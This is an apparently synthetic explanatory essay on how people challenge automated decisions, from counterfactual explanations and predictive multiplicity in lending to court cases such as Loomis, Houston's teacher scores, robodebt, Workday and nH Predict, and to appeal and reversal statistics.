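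Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence of discrimination than of prediction errors. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside because they deal with prediction errors. Huang and Grote argue that if an applicant would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. She does not need to show that she would have been good at the job.

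Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have been hired with a better score. He would still have to show that he scored badly because of his illness, and that the illness had little bearing on the work.

Even straightforward discrimination can take many counterfactuals to detect. An applicant might still be refused an interview if only her race or only her sex were changed, but be offered one if both were. With five suspect features, there are 31 combinations to check, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

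Huang and Grote are more optimistic than Freiesleben and colleagues partly because they ask only for enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant whom the model would have approved for a slightly larger loan has a good case for having a human review her file, even though nobody can yet say that the bank should have lent her the money.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

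A bank that expects a complaint has little reason to pick the explanation most useful to the person complaining. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast this with cooperative settings, such as a company helping doctors use its diagnostic software, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. They argue that when interests conflict, the side giving the explanation has far too much choice over which one to give.

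On the German Credit dataset, a common type of model produced more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. All of them can be true at once, so a bank could truthfully tell an applicant about her income without mentioning her missed payment.

The bank can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one model and tested them on another kind of model that had made the same decision. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals also changed the second model's decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could produce quite different feature attributions even when they agreed about a patient. Attributions also depend on the method and on the group with which it compares the person. In one constructed example, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the weight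 from one feature to another.

The problem is worse for attributions than for counterfactuals. Anyone who can run the model can check whether an extra €4,000 would have changed the result. But there is no single correct answer to how much income contributed to a complicated model's output, so an auditor can rule out absurd attributions and still have no way to choose among the plausible ones.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can test the model on her own cases should do so and ignore the deployer's explanations. They mean a regulator or an expert more than a loan applicant, and they leave open how much such testing can establish. But an applicant is also better off choosing the test cases herself.

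### Wrong data and what-if access

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that people should see the data used about them and be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. They call this what-if access. The applicant finds a missed payment in her file that belongs to someone else with the same name. She runs the model without it, and the output is 0.86.

Since 0.86 is above 0.80, the corrected record reverses the decision. This assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right data, which the bank can hardly dispute. She has to prove that the payment is not hers, and the correction has to be large enough to change the decision. If it had raised her estimate only to 0.79, she could still have insisted on an accurate file, but the error would not have given her a case for the loan.

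Wachter and colleagues had already suggested something similar. They proposed interfaces through which individuals or auditors could request or compute counterfactuals, so the choice would not be left entirely to the bank. They also noted that models change, which means a bank has to keep a copy of the one it used so that an applicant can query the model behind her refusal.

Huang and Grote want decision subjects to be able to test several counterfactuals of their own choosing, but they would limit the number, because with enough queries someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. They also worry that a person may waste her limited queries because she does not know which facts about her life matter. They suggest that caseworkers who know the model and the law could help her choose, much as a doctor knows what to ask a patient who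 cannot explain her headaches. This would be expensive, and they leave open how much expense is reasonable. Such help is mostly unnecessary for plain data errors, since the applicant can start by reading her file.

### Twenty models that disagree

Suppose instead that the file was right and the estimate stays at 0.76. The applicant can still point out that the bank's developers could easily have ended up with a different model. Some of their choices reflect knowledge about lending, but others are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. If they trained 20 models by the same process, all equally good on test data, 13 might refuse her and 7 approve her, a disagreement called predictive multiplicity.

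The correct decision about her, d(x), is the same whichever model the bank uses, so either the 7 models that approve her or the 13 that refuse her are wrong. At least 7 of the 20 are therefore wrong about her, and a model drawn at random from the 20 has at least a 7/20 = 0.35 chance of error. In general, Freiesleben and colleagues compare the shares of models that approve and refuse, and use the smaller one to estimate the lower bound on the chance that the decision is epistemically wrong.

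The bound depends on several assumptions. Her data must be correct, so she should fix any mistakes before comparing models. The bank must have no good reason to think its own model better than the others. The 20 models must be a random sample of those the bank might have built. Freiesleben and colleagues want developers to draw this sample without looking at the applicant's features, so that nobody can pick models to suit one side. Because 20 is also a small sample, a split of 13 to 7 means that plausibly anywhere from about 18% to 57% of all such models would approve her.

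A more basic difficulty is that 0.35 is a probability over models the bank might have ended up with. The bank has one model, and its refusal is either right or wrong, so the chance of error is 0 or 1, and the split does not show which. The bound would still have been 0.35 if the bank's model had been one of the 7 that approve her, so it cannot measure how likely this particular refusal is to be wrong.

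Such a measure requires a further premise, for instance that exactly one of the 20 models has the true probabilities and that each is equally likely to be that one. The refusal would then have a 0.35 chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues come close to this premise when they give all the models an equal claim to represent the truth. But models trained on the same records can share the same mistakes. If the bank's data understate how often people like her repay, all 20 might wrongly refuse her, and the bound would be zero. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with medical diagnosis, distinguishes multiplicity, which concerns whether a prediction could have been different, from accuracy, which concerns whether it is correct.

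So the split is a good reason for someone at the bank to review the file. It undermines the bank's confidence in the refusal, but it doesn't show that she will repay, so it is a weak reason to reverse the decision without a review. The bank might also be able to reduce the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes methods that find regions where good models disagree and adjust the models' predictions towards the known outcomes of similar cases.

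Similarly accurate models can disagree about the same person, and how many people this affects varies. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They built 78 similarly accurate alternatives and ran them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

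These figures may understate the problem, because all 78 models learned from the same training data. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They built an artificial dataset in which half the cases were equally likely to have either outcome, so good models should split evenly on them. Ten thousand models trained on the same sample disagreed far too little. Two hundred models, each trained on a different random selection from that sample, came much closer to an even split. A bank that retrains on the same records and changes only minor settings could therefore report misleadingly high agreement.

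Frohnapfel and colleagues use the same formula as the 7/20 estimate and call the result a conflict ratio, which runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. They want developers to give deployers a way to calculate it for each person, so that deployers can judge whether the system is reliable enough for that case. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give this information to the decision subject. This seems better, because she is the one with a reason to act on it.

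The result also depends on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best one's, which is a wide margin. A bank could fairly object if its decision were challenged using a model nine points less accurate than its own.

Singh and Castillo propose settling disagreement between the models before anyone has to complain, by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal". The rule had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for people who reoffend and people who don't) than averaging the models or picking one at random. It wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for the basic models they started from. But it missed 31.1% of those who did, up from 17.0%.

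They defend this trade-off by arguing that doubt should favour a person facing punishment. The argument is harder to make for loans. The same rule would give the applicant her loan, since 7 models approve her, but a bank that lent whenever any of 20 models approved an applicant would in effect lower its threshold and have to pay for the extra defaults.

### Evidence the model never had

The applicant may also know something the model's inputs don't include, such as that she has just signed a permanent contract with a better employer. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the decision. She can accept that 0.76 is right for people with her recorded features and still argue that it is no longer right for her. Freiesleben and colleagues regard such evidence as the closest she can usually get to the table's top level, because nobody can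 yet observe whether she will repay.

In a medical example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual reveals that it predicts this because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and too little iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not fit him. If he knows enough medicine to see the connection, the counterfactual helps him identify his thalassaemia as the fact to bring up, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong.

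Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence by appealing to the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that using more features in ideal predictions does not lead to more normatively wrong decisions. If mistakes are simply counted, this holds in general only for a decision threshold of 0.5.

Suppose a bank has 200 loan applicants who, on its evidence, each have an 85% chance of repaying. It lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance, so all of them get loans, and 30 default. New evidence then shows that 100 of them have a 95% chance and the other 100 have a 75% chance. The bank now lends only to the first group, of whom 5 default, and turns away 75 people who would have repaid. It makes 80 mistakes instead of 30. But if a default costs the bank four times as much as a lost customer, its losses fall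 from 120 units to 95, where one unit is the cost of a lost customer. More evidence still helps the bank by its own standards, but it doesn't always reduce the number of people the bank misjudges.

The proof also assumes that the bank has the extra information about every applicant, whether it is favorable or not. Real applicants mention the new job and leave out the divorce, so the bank has reason to discount what they volunteer. The bank also usually has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant has to persuade someone that a permanent contract is worth more than four percentage points, and neither of them can check the answer by calculation.

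## What happened when people took automated decisions to court?

Courts in the United States and Australia have heard challenges to systems that scored people, cut their care or accused them of fraud. Most of the best-known cases concern fixed rules or fairly simple statistics. Only the most recent, against the hiring software company Workday, is clearly about machine learning. Famous cases also overrepresent wins for the challengers, because few people hear about a claim that a judge dismisses early.

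### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate their risk of reoffending from one to ten. Northpointe has described the scores as weighted sums of items such as age at first arrest, which is ordinary statistics, but it keeps the weights secret.

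Loomis could read his scores in the report, and all three were high. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Yet the report contained a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be.

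Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin. But without the weights COMPAS used, nobody could show that Loomis's score was wrong.

Loomis lost in July 2016, about three years after his sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it does not determine the sentence. The sentencing judge had given independent reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. According to a case summary by Midpage, the state answered the objection to COMPAS's secrecy by arguing that Loomis could see his scores and itemised answers and challenge any inaccuracies. The court considered this sufficient, but it required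 future reports to include a written warning about the secret method and the limits of the evidence for it. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices also noted concerns about race and the lack of any testing on Wisconsin's own population.

So a court can accept a secret score if the defendant sees the inputs and the judge reads a warning. The argument about inputs is weak, because Loomis could check whether an answer was true but not whether it was given the right weight. The warning doesn't help much either, since a judge can't tell from it whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. The finding that the score made no difference is harder to dispute. If that is true, an error in the score did Loomis no harm, but his only evidence for it was the judge's statement, made after he had complained.

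### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

Less than a year later, a federal judge in Texas was much less tolerant of secrecy. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results by comparing those results with what the students' earlier scores predicted. Courthouse News reports that the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. According to the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017), it dismissed 221 teachers in a single year because of their EVAAS scores.

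Teachers received their scores as part of their evaluations, but neither they nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores or verify that they were right (Education Week, 2017). The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. Prominent academics testified for each side about the method's merits, but the teachers' experts could not reproduce the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed one of the teachers' claims to go to trial, that the district had denied them due process by giving them no means of checking their scores. The judge was troubled that the district did not promptly correct errors even when it knew about them. The district's reason was that each score depended on everyone else's, so correcting one teacher's data meant paying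 SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could change the other teachers' scores.

The judge rejected the claim that the measure was too irrational to be lawful, since the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The teachers also had no right to SAS's source code, which could stay secret. But if the district could not let teachers check their scores, the remedy was to stop it from dismissing them because of those scores, and it would have to find another way to evaluate them. Under European law, by contrast, a court or regulator examines the secret material and decides how much of it the person may see.

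The case never went to trial. In October 2017, more than three years after the union sued, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not verify. The teachers secured this agreement without having to prove that any particular score was wrong. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the agreement ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the judge's standard. The teachers were in a stronger position than Loomis because the district had openly planned to dismiss people for low scores and so could hardly claim that the scores made no difference.

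### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people live at home. Idaho set each person's budget with a formula fitted to past spending, essentially a regression in a spreadsheet. In 2011, many adults with developmental disabilities learned by letter, with no explanation, that their budgets had fallen. Officials said the formula was a trade secret. Some of those affected sued in January 2012 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

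The state had to hand over the formula during the lawsuit, and experts for the claimants analyzed it. Officials had discarded about two thirds of their records because of errors before fitting the formula to the rest. The officials' own tests had also found differences between regions that they could not explain. In March 2016, the judge held that the formula was so unreliable that setting budgets with it violated due process. The state settled the following year, agreeing to develop a new method and to protect people's budgets in the meantime.

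Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas judged how many hours of home care a person needed. The state then brought in an algorithm that applied fixed rules to about 60 answers from a long questionnaire and sorted people into groups, each with its own number of hours. After an assessor's visit, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, learned that her care would drop from 56 hours a week to 32.

Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas obtained the rules and worked through clients' cases by hand. The litigation showed that the software overlooked problems related to diabetes and handled cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and in most cases reduced their hours. But a state court struck the system down in 2018 on other grounds, because officials had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments.

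That ruling helped everyone in the programme, including people who could never have found an error in their own assessment. But it did not settle how much care anyone needed. Arkansas was free to adopt another method, and some people lost care under that one too. The Idaho ruling was about the formula's reliability, so any new formula there had to be more reliable.

Even an accurate formula may leave out something the law treats as relevant. CISAC recommends that if a benefit depends on medical necessity, people should be able to show that necessity with facts the automated process did not consider. At its workshop, a woman with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after the agency introduced a new automated assessment.

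### False accusations of fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It followed fixed rules to compare what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so someone who had worked for six weeks and claimed benefits for the next six could seem to have concealed income.

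When the records did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she had stopped checking once her benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud and demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Many people first heard about the fraud finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, and the notices gave them few facts to dispute.

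By August 2015, MiDAS had made 40,195 findings of fraud without human involvement. The state later reviewed them and concluded that 85% were wrong. People had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff involvement did not make the findings reliable, and the comparison does not show how much it helped, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and under a 2017 settlement Michigan reviewed the findings and refunded people it had wrongly accused. Compensation for the harm took longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a separate case that also began in 2015, the state argued that people could not sue it for damages for violating the Michigan constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2022, and the state settled for $20 million.

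### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme calculated debts with little more than division. Entitlement to benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the system took their income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period the records covered and compared the average with what they had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefits. Her average would be A$500 a fortnight, so the system would count A$500 as unreported income in each fortnight for which she had correctly reported nothing.

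She would learn of the discrepancy from an automatic letter asking her to confirm or update her income. People often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) recounts. If she could not explain the difference, the system treated the average as correct and raised a debt. The department could also add a 10% "recovery fee".

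The averaging method was simple enough to check without source code, and people who appealed often won. Between 2016 and 2022, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it. These figures come from *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal.

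In March 2017, one tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that averaging was unlawful. He had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions did not address whether averaging was lawful. Its lawyers found no grounds to challenge his decision, but the department kept using averaging and did not mention the decision in later cases. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with debts could not cite them. In May 2018, someone in the department advised against challenging another loss because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

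In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government consented to court declarations that the debt of Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, was invalid. Eight days earlier, the law firm Gordon Legal had filed the class action. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It withdrew the debts and promised to refund the money, and in November 2020 it agreed to pay a further A$112 million.

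When the court approved that settlement in June 2021, the judge saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to obtain evidence, then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members used them in 2024 to try to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the risk that it was, and the government negotiated again.

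In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier sums, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People from whom it recovered money on an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

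About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). As of October 2026, the fixed payments were expected to end in March 2027 and payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some claimants will therefore have waited more than ten years. The scheme cost A$971 million but saved only A$406 million, against a target of A$4.7 billion, according to Royal Commission figures cited by AAP.

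### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and got none of them, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Other applicants joined him. They allege that Workday's tools learned from biased data or copied employers' past discrimination, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

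The plaintiffs are challenging three Workday features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes them based on Workday's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on.

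Mobley knew only that employers had rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggests automation but does not show which software was responsible or why it rejected him. In the United States, people refused credit are entitled to know the main reasons, but rejected job applicants are usually not told why.

Workday maintains that it is a software vendor and that employers make the decisions. The judge has let the claimants argue that it acts as the employers' agent, a theory the federal employment discrimination agency supported (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). In May 2025 she also gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls preliminary approval a low bar. Workday then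 argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people (HR Dive). The judge again refused to dismiss the case (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The claimants also want class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and to break up the existing group. It argues there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says claimants described the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a challenged feature as from the 112 that had.

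The last argument has some force, since employers reject most applicants with or without software. But it relies on what claimants remember of their own applications, and it cannot show whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where the features were on. According to Workday, the claimants' expert could not test this because the data Workday disclosed did not include applicants' ages. A presumption of causation like the one German courts must now apply to credit scores would help these applicants considerably.

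The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, and the claimants have won no compensation.

### What helped the challengers

Seeing the formula helped most where the formula itself contained the mistake. In Idaho and Arkansas, it let people who had complained about a puzzling cut show specific faults, a chance Loomis never had. A judge can follow a spreadsheet or a sum divided by 26, but a machine learning model may have no single line that is wrong. The claimants against Workday might learn less from its source code than from the results for thousands of applicants of different ages and races. This makes the earlier victories an uncertain guide to cases about machine learning.

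Experts needed something to examine. Those in Idaho could study the state's formula and records. Loomis's expert could only list what the judge did not know, and Mobley's lacked the data to test the age claim. In Houston, secrecy hurt the district's case, because the teachers argued that nobody could check the scores, and their experts' difficulty in doing so supported that argument.

Collective action made the cases affordable. The first stage of the robodebt class action cost A$8.4 million in legal fees, while the government had recovered an average of only about A$2,000 from each of the 381,000 people who paid robodebts. The law firm Gordon Legal agreed to be paid only if the case succeeded, and the judge doubted that anyone could have brought it without that arrangement. In the American cases, unions, civil rights groups and legal aid lawyers took on much of the cost.

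People who challenged only their own decision often did little to help anyone else. The robodebt tribunal could cancel a debt, but the department treated each loss as applying only to that recipient. Australia tried to fix this with a 2024 law, which requires the new tribunal to publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law. It also lets the tribunal's president refer an important issue to a senior panel, whose hearing the agency must attend. Kyrou believes that these and other changes would have led the tribunal to confront robodebt by March 2017, but acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle.

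Challenging a whole system in court has its own difficulties. The challengers must show that enough people were treated the same way. This was easy for robodebt because one calculation produced all the debts, but it is much harder for software that hundreds of employers configure differently. Group settlements can also leave people out. About 254,000 of the 648,000 people in the robodebt class got no share of the first settlement, yet lost the right to sue over the same claims. Some had never paid anything towards their debts. Most of the others had supplied payslips and bank statements, so their debts were based on their real income. The 2026 settlement also pays nothing to people who never had a debt based on averaging, even if the letters caused them great distress.

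## Who appeals, and how often do appeals succeed?

Most people who challenge a decision never go to court. They ask the organisation that made it to reconsider, and a few then go to an outside body. American health insurers must report how often this happens, so their figures are a good place to start, but they cover all denials and do not show which ones involved software.

### Denials and appeals in American health insurance

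Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled Americans. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval in advance for some kinds of care, a process called prior authorisation. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, up from 7.5% in 2019, but the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered.

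The figures are quite different for the plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers denied 19% of claims from providers in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Members appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, roughly three in a thousand. KFF calculates that insurers upheld the denial in 66% of appeals, although its published counts give 63%.

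| Programme and year | Denials appealed | Appeals that fully or partly succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | Under 1% | About 34% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Traditional Medicare: ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Traditional Medicare: hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Traditional Medicare: medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

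Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from what the insurers count. The Medicare Advantage figures cover care that a patient is still waiting for, while the marketplace figures cover bills for care already received. Insurers also count corrected paperwork errors differently. If a clinic misspells a patient's name, gets a denial, corrects the form and is paid, the marketplace data no longer include the denial. In Medicare Advantage, when a doctor wins an appeal by supplying a missing document, the insurer reports a reversal. Many marketplace denials may also be hard to overturn, since 13% of the reasons insurers gave were that the plan excluded the service, and only 5% were that the care was medically unnecessary.

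Appeal and reversal rates also vary among Medicare Advantage insurers. CVS Health's members appealed 19.9% of denials, and Kaiser's only 1.6%. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the decisions it reconsidered, and Centene 95.5%. An insurer that reverses about 95% of the denials it reconsiders may be making poor first decisions, asking for too little information at the start, or granting nearly every appeal to avoid disputes. The published data can't show which explanation is correct, because they don't include which services the insurer denied.

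### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The 80.7% figure covers only the Medicare Advantage denials that somebody appealed. These may be quite unlike the rest, so the figure doesn't show that about four in five of all denials are wrong.

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, s the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Suppose for now that every reversal corrected a mistake and that every denial the insurer upheld was right. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

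a·s + (1 − a)·u.

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the error rate is 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885u, or about 0.093 + 0.885u, where u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, the error rate would be 80.7%. If only 5% of unappealed denials were wrong, it would be 13.7%. Nobody knows u, so the appeals data are consistent with any error rate from 9.3% to 97.8%.

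One would expect u to be lower than s, because people with good cases have more reason to appeal. The figures for traditional Medicare partly fit this. Few people appealed denials of medical equipment, and most of them won, while many more appealed denials of ambulance transport, and most of them lost. But the figures for hospital outpatient services don't fit the pattern, and three services are too few to establish one. Some good cases also never reach an appeal, because the patient is too ill to pursue one or doesn't know she can.

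Appeals can still establish a minimum number of errors, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a purely theoretical paper about content moderation on online platforms. Each reversal is a decision the platform took back, so the number of reversals cannot exceed the number of errors, whoever chose to appeal. If only the most determined users appeal, the minimum will be far below the true number of errors, but still valid. In the paper's invented example, a platform makes a million removals and aims for no more than 3%, or 30,000, to be wrong. It reverses 47,000, so it has missed its target, even though nobody has examined the removals that went unappealed.

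The argument assumes that the second reviewer sees the same evidence as the first and applies the same standard. In the example, the conclusion would fail only if more than 36.2% of the platform's reversals were not real admissions of error, for instance because it restored posts out of goodwill. American insurers have a much stronger case that their reversals were not admissions of error, since KFF warns that some of the original requests may have lacked documents. If missing documents explained half of the Medicare Advantage reversals, the minimum would fall from 9.3% to about 4.6%. Those patients would still have waited longer for care, but the insurer's first decision would have been reasonable on the evidence it had.

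For marketplace plans, the minimum error rate is about 0.1% of denials, which is compatible with almost any real rate. A better estimate requires someone to review denials that nobody appealed, preferably a random sample. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even this may miss errors if the reviewers share the mistaken interpretation of the rules built into the original system. In a rare case, Michigan officials reviewed a whole set of the state's automated fraud findings instead of waiting for complaints.

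### The dispute over nH Predict

The selection problem is central to a prominent lawsuit about nH Predict, an algorithm used in Medicare Advantage. The algorithm forecasts, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which began managing this kind of care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020.

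In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the tool in place of medical professionals to override patients' own doctors, and that it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. It also alleges that the company kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. No court has made a finding on these allegations.

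Healthcare Dive reports that, according to the suit, more than 90% of the denials were overturned after an appeal. That figure covers only appealed denials, so it isn't an error rate for all denials. If people appealed 0.2% of denials and won 90% of the time, the reversals would amount to 0.18% of all denials, and the 99.8% that were never appealed might be mostly right or mostly wrong. Reversals also don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts. A patient might win an appeal over a shorter stay and then leave the facility on exactly the day nH Predict had estimated, or might stay far longer than the estimate without ever receiving a denial.

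UnitedHealth Group rejects the central allegation. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that estimates a patient's likely progress, length of stay and need for help at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not deny it. If they are unsure whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians. The company says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

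The brief also acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers it to a physician. The forecast could therefore influence when a patient's coverage comes into question, even if the physician who ends the coverage never looks at it. The company replies that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

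In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims remain, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The claimants could win on this point without showing that any patient was medically entitled to more care. One loss they claim is that members overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

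In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It can keep the source code, data and rules secret. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions.

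The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This justified ordering the disclosure of earlier records, but it is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because UnitedHealth brought in the tool and the company that ran its reviews at the same time, and either could have caused the increase.

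In May, magistrate judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the claimants until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, just over four years after it began.

### Appeals against social media platforms

The largest record of appeals comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. The act lets users complain to a platform about a decision on their posts or accounts, and then take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. In the act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

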